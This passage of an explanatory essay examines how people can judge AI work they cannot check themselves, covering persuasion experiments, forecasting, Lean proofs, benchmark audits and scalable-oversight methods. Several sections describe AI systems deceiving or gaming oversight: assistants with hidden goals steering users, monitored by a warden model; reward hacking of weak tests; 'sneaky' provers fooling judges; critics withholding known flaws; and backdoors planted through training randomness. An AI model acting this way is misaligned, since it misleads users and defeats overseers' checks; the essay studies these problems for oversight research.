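When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on the attitudes of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

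These experiments demonstrate superhuman persuasion directly, which expert panels can't do for superhuman accuracy. Being more persuasive means changing more minds or raising more money. The researchers randomly assigned people to persuaders and measured both outcomes, so nobody had to judge whose arguments were better. In the first two experiments, the AI had a larger estimated effect than every individual debater and layperson, not only the average one. These results apply to text conversations between strangers, though, and people may be more persuasive face to face or with friends.

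A shift of 13 points towards a policy doesn't show that the policy is good or that the arguments for it were true. The measurements would have come out just as well if the AI had made up its facts. Similarly, when an AI system's explanation persuades every expert on a panel grading its work, their agreement could reflect the system's skill at explaining rather than its accuracy.

### Whether true answers are easier to argue for

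One reply is that an honest adviser has an advantage. A persuader who is right can point to real evidence, while one who is wrong has to hide some of it or invent something that might conflict with what the judge knows. If so, better persuaders would help judges more by arguing for correct answers than they would harm them by arguing for incorrect ones.

The quiz offers some support for this. People who took it alone were wrong on 29.8% of questions, so Claude's 12.2-point improvement removed about 41% of the errors they would have made. Its 15.1-point reduction lost about 22% of the answers they would have got right. For human advisers, the figures are 26% and 11%. By this measure, correcting people was easier than misleading them for both kinds of adviser. But Claude was better than the human advisers at both, so having a more persuasive adviser didn't protect the quiz takers from being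 misled.

On policy questions, Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that accuracy made persuaders more convincing. They used an automated system to check the factual claims in the conversations against web searches. Persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive. The AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when limited to human speed and length. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion among 13 groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Participants hardly noticed inaccurate claims, whose share had a correlation of just 0.05 with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

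The comparison between 89% and 75% is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only thirteen groups and the researchers did not randomly assign people to hear true or false claims. Liu and colleagues did randomly assign correct and incorrect answers. The correlation of 0.05 is harder to dismiss, because truth can help an honest persuader only if listeners notice when something is false.

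The later systems also didn't rely on the confident wording that seemed to help Claude in the quiz. They used fewer words expressing total certainty than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for those words did not reduce their advantage. A judge who has learned to discount a confident tone may therefore still accept a long list of plausible claims.

The quiz may have differed from the policy conversations because people could check more of what they were told. Many quiz takers knew some of the answers, but few people can verify 37 claims about public policy in 15 minutes. An opponent who points out the false claims could help, which is the hope behind debate between AI systems.

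### An AI adviser that warns the user

A judge could also get help from a second AI system, which *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) calls a warden. The warden reads the conversation between a user and an AI assistant and can privately warn the user, but it can't see the assistant's hidden reasoning or block its messages.

They tested it with 120 people, each of whom made four decisions with an AI assistant's help: which candidate to hire, whether to give a coding assistant access to their files, which business strategy to pitch, and which fund to invest in. For two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The smallest reduction, 19 percentage points for hiring, was not statistically significant.

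The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the manipulative assistant, Gemini 3 Flash. In simulations where AI systems also played the user, manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. This suggests that a warden need not be as capable as the system it monitors, which is encouraging for scalable oversight. But the simulated users did not represent people well, as Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single model predicted human decisions well.

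The warden also raised false alarms. In the hiring task, for example, it sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the user. When the assistant was honest, people with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the decision the assistant was meant to help them reach than people without one.

Half of the assistants in the experiment were manipulative, probably a much larger share than most users would encounter. If losing a decision to a false alarm is as bad as losing one to manipulation, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of assistants are manipulative, since 8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) is about 0.2. In the simulations, where the loss from false alarms was 14.8 points, the threshold is about 40%. These figures may overstate the harm from false alarms, because users who refused an honest assistant access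 to a folder often offered it the specific files it needed.

A warden looks for signs of manipulation, so it may not help when an honest assistant is wrong. Users in the experiment had the candidate profiles or the odds for each fund, so they could recheck that information after a warning. On a question that neither the user nor the warden can check, the warden might find nothing to report when an assistant with no hidden goal makes a mistake.

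## Demonstration: proofs, tests and outcomes

On some questions, judges need no warden, because anyone who has found the right answer can show everyone else that it is right. In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and A. L. Ellis set out four conditions for this in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*:

1. The group agrees on a system of concepts to work in, such as arithmetic.
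2. The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who have not solved the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when somebody proposes it.
4. A member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others why it is correct.

The better a task meets these conditions, the fewer correct members a group needs to reach the right answer. Laughlin and Ellis found that one was generally enough on mathematical problems. Nobody can demonstrate an answer on matters of taste or opinion, and a view usually needs majority support to prevail.

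Some tasks allow only partial demonstration. When people try to work out a hidden rule, one counterexample is enough to refute a proposed rule, but no number of fitting examples proves it. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with individuals on this kind of task. The groups found the correct rule about as often as the second-best of four individuals, which suggests that a member who was right needed at least one supporter. They matched the best individual at rejecting rules that didn't fit the evidence, which makes sense because a single member could refute a rule by pointing to a counterexample.

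The number of supporters needed makes a large difference. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others:

| Correct members needed to convince the group | Chance that the group gets it right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 (a majority) | 8% |

By Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote among people who are usually wrong is wrong even more often than they are individually. But when one correct member can convince the rest, adding people helps, however weak they are. Twenty people who each have a 10% chance of solving a problem would together solve it 88% of the time.

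When an AI system surpasses its judges' knowledge, they may not be able to recognise a correct solution. Evaluators can still confirm the answer if they have a check that doesn't depend on the judges' understanding, such as the rules of a game, a later event or a computer program.

### Contests

The loser of a chess game doesn't need to understand the winning moves, because the rules decide who won. Chess organisations turn results into ratings with a formula devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, which predicts a player's average score when a win counts as 1 and a draw as half:

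A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If A is rated 400 points above B, the exponent is −1 and A's expected score is 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. After the game, A's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where the constant K sets how fast ratings change. With K = 20, A gains 1.8 points for a win and loses 18.2 for a defeat.

Evaluators can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate a rating gap from a score. The engine that beat Nakamura 14–2 while playing without one of its knights averaged 0.875 points per game, which is what the formula predicts for a player rated about 340 points above him. The estimate has a wide margin of error because it comes from only sixteen games, but it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the engine's moves were good.

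The formula also quantifies the problem of Manheim's grandmaster, who could not measure much stronger engines by playing them. In 100 games, he would expect to score about 1 point against an engine rated 800 points above him and 0.1 points against one rated 1,200 above.

Adding up gaps in this way assumes that a player is equally strong against every opponent. A system like Burden's hypothetical Deep Blue, which beats the world champion but loses to an amateur, would violate that assumption. People also have to choose the opponents and time limits, and decide whether winning the game is evidence of anything else they care about.

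An Elo-style rating is only as objective as the results behind it. In chess, a 400-point lead shows that a player wins games. Chatbot Arena uses a similar formula but counts a user's vote as a win, so the same lead there shows that a model wins votes.

### Forecasts and outcomes

A forecast becomes checkable when the event happens or fails to happen. Evaluators can then work out its Brier score, or squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening:

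| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The accurate forecast gets the best average score, so a forecaster gains nothing by sounding more confident than the evidence warrants. This is a large advantage over relying on human judges, who often reward confidence.

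But it can take many questions to show which of two good forecasters is better. If one always forecasts 70% for such events and the other always forecasts 60%, the first has a better average score by only 0.01. After 50 independent questions, the worse forecaster would still be ahead about one time in five. It would take roughly 340 questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

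AI systems have improved quickly on this measure. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that they would stay ahead until about mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, and humans took third and fourth.

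Luck affects who comes first among hundreds of entrants, so three places in the top five are better evidence than the win alone. But the three results may not be independent, because AI forecasters built on the same language models could make similar forecasts and get lucky together. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies describes tournament placings as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. He also cites a July finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI systems had "probably reached parity" with skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark, meaning that the data showed no clear difference between them.

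People still write the questions and decide how they resolved. One question in the cup was whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. Someone had to decide what counted as a restriction, and a vague definition could give a good forecast a bad score.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Experts can grade proofs, as they did at the mathematical olympiad, but research proofs are longer and their gaps are harder to find. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten unpublished research problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, they found that AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two passed expert review. OpenAI then tried the problems with a newer model and estimated that at least six of its attempts were probably correct.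 Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

A *proof assistant* moves this work to a computer. The most prominent is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem by a fixed set of rules. For example, to use the theorem "every multiple of 4 is even" to show that 12 is even, the author must also prove that 12 is a multiple of 4. The kernel rejects the step if that proof is missing or faulty.

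The kernel only checks the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, an AI system or a random process produced it. Only the kernel needs to be trustworthy. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to occur in the others. These versions are therefore closer to the independent judges of Condorcet's theorem than a panel of language models is.

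The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Suppose someone formalises it as "for every number N, there are primes p and q larger than N that differ by at most 2". This version allows p and q to be the same prime, an error that is easy to miss. It therefore follows from the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. A person has to notice that the statement isn't the twin prime conjecture.

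### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can become infinite in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can, with a paper and a Lean formalisation. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model formalised it in 17 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

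The proof uses an outside force to drive the fluid. The official problem allows this, but the proof doesn't show whether a flow can break down without such a force. Three days later, the institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute will award a prize only after a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

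A Lean formalisation doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen illustrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

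The Navier–Stokes paper also differs from its Lean version. To bound the derivatives of one function, the paper uses four additional derivatives of another function, while the Lean version uses five and so proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

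If so, the Lean proof supports the theorem, but the written argument still needs referees. Their review matters to mathematicians who want to use a lemma from the paper and to anyone who wants to learn from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had so far learned little from it.

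### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, organised into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation.

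OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. All three came from the group without Lean proofs, as thezvi noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, claims and hypotheses. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, but Infobae credits outside experts.

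Mathematicians had not checked all 722 results, so the three withdrawals do not establish a low error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Readers of those results are in much the same position as the First Proof reviewers, but have far more to read.

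Formalising a result does not show whether it matters. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent user of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Lean also can't establish that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were already in the literature, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the site's owner didn't know of a solution.

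### A proof nobody has read

A different result has had the most thorough independent check so far. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge says he has not yet mastered all the mathematics in it.

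The next day, people who develop and use Lean certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library |
| Does the code run without errors? | Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof |
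| Does the code prove that particular statement? | Two independent tools compared the statements |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof |

Only the first check depends on people understanding mathematics, and they had to read a short statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers used in the last check have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

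Someone could also fool a proof assistant by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran his checks with Claude Code, a coding tool built on the model that helped find the proof. Other people can rerun the same programs without Claude, and many have, so the evidence doesn't depend on Claude's opinion.

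The human part of the check is harder when the problem is difficult to state. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory. Five physicists on a committee convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean formalisation matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The steps may be as secure as those in the Riemann proof, but the match between the formal statement and the intended problem rests on the judgment of five people, who could share a mistake.

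If the Riemann proof is correct, Alpöge and Claude together solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. Alpöge chose the approach, and by his own account Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. We can't infer from this how either would have done alone, or how often Claude succeeds on other problems. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would give a much better idea of the model's success rate.

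### Tests and answer keys

Few tasks come with a proof, so developers usually test software by running it on examples. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, and its tests check that it returns 5 for (2, 5) and 9 for (1, 9). A program that always returns the second number passes both tests. If a developer rewards a model for passing the tests, training may reinforce this kind of shortcut. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for raising a score without doing the task better. Wen and colleagues' trained model similarly wrote programs that exploited judges' simple tests.

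Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, in which an AI system has to change code so that it passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

If those tests rejected every correct solution, a flawless programmer would score no more than about 84%. A system could score higher only by producing details that the tests check for but that are missing from the task description. It could do this by remembering the original solution, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

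The audit concentrated on problems that models failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that are too strict. It was less likely to find tests that are too lenient, because a wrong program that passes isn't counted as a failure. The physicists' audit of Humanity's Last Exam had the same limitation.

Mathematical benchmarks have similar faults even when a computer marks the answers. FrontierMath consists of very difficult problems whose final answers a program can check. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

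A correct final answer is also weaker evidence than a correct proof. A system may reach the right number through a faulty argument or a good guess, and a program that checks only the number can't detect this. A Lean proof would establish that the answer follows from the formal statement, but someone would still have to write that statement correctly.

### Work that nobody can check in time

Binayak Dasgupta points out in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to the proof checker Lean. They do have experiments, which are slower and noisier but can still show that a drug or an alloy works. For some other kinds of work, experiments are unavailable or would take too long to be useful.

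A company that asks an AI system and its own executives for a strategy can follow only one of the two plans. If the AI's plan succeeds, the executives' plan might have succeeded too. One outcome is also very weak evidence. Suppose one adviser's plans succeed 60% of the time and another's 50%. Evaluators would need the outcomes of about 200 plans from each adviser for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. A company that made one major decision a year would need about 400 years to try all 400 plans.

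Research judgment has the same problem. A funding agency that follows an AI system's advice learns what happened to the projects it supported, but not what the rejected ones would have found. Success can also take decades to recognise. When a system recommends research that experts consider a dead end, as with the treatments in Manheim's example, the experts may never fund the work that would prove them wrong.

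The outcome of long-term advice may become visible too late to help. By the time someone can score a 20-year pension forecast, the person who relied on it has retired and the developer has replaced the system many times.

Evaluators could instead test a system on questions that resolve quickly, but its skill on these may not carry over to other questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But policy advice needs conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts there thought that AI systems were still worse at them than the best human forecasters, although a new benchmark was not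 yet ready.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. Suppose a forecaster predicts that crime will rise if a city cuts its budget. If the city doesn't cut its budget, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. If it does, crime may rise for some other reason, so the forecaster could be right about the rise but wrong about its cause. Evaluators can sometimes use a randomised trial to test the cause, but nobody can randomly assign a country to a war or a company to a merger.

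Parts of such advice may still be checkable. An accountant can recalculate the costs in a strategy paper, and a researcher can look up its sources. Errors in either are good reason to distrust the paper, but even if there are none, the judge still has to decide whether the plan is wise.

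## Helping a judge evaluate work beyond their expertise

A judge who can't tell whether a plan is wise may still be able to tell whether one of its steps is sound, or whether a criticism of the plan is fair. Most proposals for scalable oversight try to replace a judgment that is too hard with easier ones like these. They depend on work being easier to evaluate than to produce.

### Is evaluating easier than producing?

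Some tasks are obviously easier to check than to do. As Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no effort to check. The dispute is about whether this is also true of work such as research, which has no such simple check.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, thinks the premise holds there too. He took the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to be arguing that people couldn't verify an AI system's contributions to *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replied that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gave little argument for this, but Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued for it at length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment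 approach*.

Leike argues that people can compare two smartphones without being able to build one, and that a company can assess an employee in far less time than the job takes. His most relevant example is peer review. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet two committees reviewing the same submissions agreed on 77% of them.

The 77% agreement is consistent with the earlier finding that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, since both figures fit committees that each accept about 23% of submissions. Committees choosing at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, so 77% agreement is a kappa of about 0.35. The reviewers clearly recognised something in those 12 hours, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that a paper's findings are true than it is of what gets a paper accepted.

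John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is completely wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers overlook. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI systems to miss flaws in the same way, because they don't know what to look for.

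The example of a badly designed refrigerator is consistent with the premise that evaluation is easier than production, since finding its flaws might take a day of research and designing a better one would take far longer. But it also shows that the easier task can still be too hard for the person doing it. Leike's claim is similarly limited, since he claims an advantage for people with AI help only over AI systems of similar ability.

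He also lists exceptions. Dietary supplements often don't work, because buyers can't test them without a laboratory. A malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. When suspicious code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

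This can matter even if the system isn't malicious. A commenter on the post *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that selecting research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects for research that fools the reviewer. Choosing the best-liked of 100 answers has the same problem.

A judge may do well at evaluating work beyond their expertise if an AI system looks for the flaws and the judge only has to check them. It can be harder to check that a program has no security holes than to write a secure one, because the author can stick to methods they understand, while the reviewer has to allow for anything an author might have done. But someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in.

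Some flaws are hard to identify even with this help. One example from the discussion under Wentworth's post is a product with 100 parts, each made by a different worker, that fails if any part is faulty. If it fails, a worker may be unable to tell whether their own part was the cause without a large and expensive investigation.

### Splitting a task into easier parts

If a judge can't evaluate a whole task, they may be able to evaluate its parts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*, which works as follows:

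1. An expert breaks a question into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The expert combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.
5. The expert uses the improved model to answer harder questions in the same way.

In one test task, a table gives each number from 1 to 64 a number to jump to, and the model has to work out where a starting number leads after up to 64 jumps. Suppose the expert can look up only one jump at a time. The model's answers are random at first, so the expert answers one-jump questions alone, and the model learns from those answers. The expert can then answer a two-jump question by asking the model for one jump, then for the next jump from there. Once the model has learned two-jump answers, the expert can combine two of them to get four jumps.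 After six doublings, the model can answer 64-jump questions directly.

This can work even if nobody knows the answer to a 64-jump question, but every answer depends on the ones below it. If the model got 1% of single jumps wrong and those errors were never corrected, it would get only about 53% of 64-jump questions right. Further training can fix the errors if the expert knows where each jump leads, but an expert who is wrong about the jumps would train the model to be wrong too.

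Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five such tasks, with a simple program in place of the human expert. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The method needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, which is encouraging if expert time is scarce. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks. Wentworth expects even a single act of delegation to go wrong, and thinks repeating it at every level would make things worse.

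*Recursive reward modelling* applies a similar idea to judging work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic method, in which a model learns from a user's feedback what the user wants, and developers then train an agent to earn high rewards from that model. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) outlines the recursive version, in which developers train the first agent on human feedback alone. Each agent then helps people judge the next agent's work on a harder task.

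Suppose a developer wants an agent that writes reviews of medical research. A doctor doesn't have time to read 200 trials to judge one review, but can tell whether a summary matches a single trial. The developer first trains an agent to summarise trials, with the doctor as judge. The doctor then uses the summaries to judge whole reviews, and the developer trains a second agent on those judgments. If the summaries never mention patients who dropped out, and the doctor doesn't notice, the second agent can get full marks for reviews that also leave out those patients.

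Leike hopes recursive reward modelling will work long enough to supervise AI systems that do much of the remaining alignment research. He doesn't expect it to keep working indefinitely as tasks get harder.

### Critiques and answers that are easier to check

Critiques are a simpler kind of help. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire codebase. A person would miss many of the bugs, but if a second model flagged a possible bug, the person could much more easily tell whether it was real. The judge then only has to know enough to recognise the point once somebody makes it, which is one of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstration.

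In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Leike calls this effect surprisingly strong, because the model was not superhuman and people didn't find the task hard. For the same reasons, the result is limited evidence about work that judges could not evaluate without help.

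A critic may also leave out flaws that it can detect. The researchers compared how well their models could classify an answer as flawed with how well they could describe the flaw. Leike reports that the gap was small but didn't shrink as the models got larger. A judge who depends on the critic can't tell from a short list of criticisms whether the work is good or the critic left flaws out.

In 2024, OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code. People inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the researchers knew which bugs a critique should mention. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people working with CriticGPT did not do better than CriticGPT alone. The paper also notes that critics that find more real flaws tend to invent more false ones, and that people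 may help to manage this trade-off.

False criticisms can do a lot of harm when the judge lacks the expertise to check them. Suppose a critic makes five false criticisms of a correct answer, and the judge has an independent 20% chance of believing each one. The judge will believe at least one of them about 67% of the time. Asking an AI critic to find more flaws could therefore cause judges to reject more good work.

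*Prover–verifier games* are designed to make the work itself easier to check. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed them in 2021, and in 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used one to train language models on school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, while a "sneaky" prover earned rewards for incorrect ones that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

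As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, while training a model only to reach correct answers could make its solutions harder to follow. These results suggest that developers can train a model to write for a weaker reader. But people also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Wen and colleagues' judges similarly became worse at judging the work of a model trained to win approval.

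The researchers knew the correct answers to these problems and used them to train the verifier and to decide which solutions to reward. On a question that nobody can answer, developers could only hope that a model trained this way would keep writing solutions that are honest as well as easy to follow.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

Another approach, *weak-to-strong generalisation*, relies on the model to learn more than the judge can teach, without improving the judge. Developers train a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker supervisor and test whether the student becomes more accurate than the supervisor. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this using small models as supervisors, to stand in for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves.

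They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*. The ceiling in this formula is the accuracy that the same strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72%, and the ceiling (the student's accuracy if trained on correct labels) is 80%, the student has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6, of the gap. A student that only matched its supervisor would recover 0, and one that reached the ceiling would recover 1.

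The measure becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 79.2% also recovers 0.6 of the gap, but an error of one percentage point in the student's measured accuracy would change the result by 0.5. The same error would change the result in the first example by only 0.05.

Burns and colleagues found that students usually outperformed their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 after learning from a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2. To get this result, they added a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to stick to confident answers even when the supervisor disagreed. Students recovered much less of the gap when they learned to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to RLHF.

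The added term was meant to stop the student from imitating the supervisor's mistakes. Like the copy of the panel in the 100-question example, a student that matches all of its supervisor's labels is only as accurate as the supervisor. If a student is already more accurate than its supervisor, training it to match more of the labels can therefore make it less accurate.

The student is more likely to imitate the supervisor's mistakes if they are systematic. It can easily learn a consistent preference for longer answers, for example, but it can't predict random slips and may learn the correct rule instead. The mistakes people make about work beyond their expertise are probably more often systematic.

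Several supervisors may do better than one. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained weak models only on human-level data and combined their outputs, one word fragment at a time, to supervise a stronger model. It reports significant improvements, including on kinds of data that the models had not seen in training. Combining supervisors helps less when they make the same mistakes, because they then amount to only a few independent judges.

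Researchers have since had AI agents search for training methods that recover more of the performance gap, according to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, expect agents to invent their own measures later. A hidden flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

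They also point out a general limit of weak-to-strong training. Researchers can calculate the performance gap recovered only on tasks with an answer key, because they need correct labels to measure the ceiling and the student's accuracy. When a student overrules its human supervisors on a task without an answer key, the only evidence that it is right is its success on other tasks. To rely on that evidence, researchers would have to predict when such training carries over to new tasks.

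### Sandwiching and its reanalysis

Researchers can test an oversight method if someone other than the judges knows the answers. In *sandwiching*, non-expert judges use the method to try to get good answers from a model that knows more about the subject than they do, and experts check the results. The judges are in roughly the position that experts will be in once AI systems surpass them.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2022 with a very simple method, in which people chatted with an unreliable model before answering questions. The questions came from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about long stories. People had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. On both tests, people using the model did better than the model alone and better than people without it. Bowman and colleagues suggested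 that cross-examining the model had helped.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign of this for MMLU. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none. They probably asked more about harder questions, so this doesn't mean that asking misled them. But it fits a simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer.

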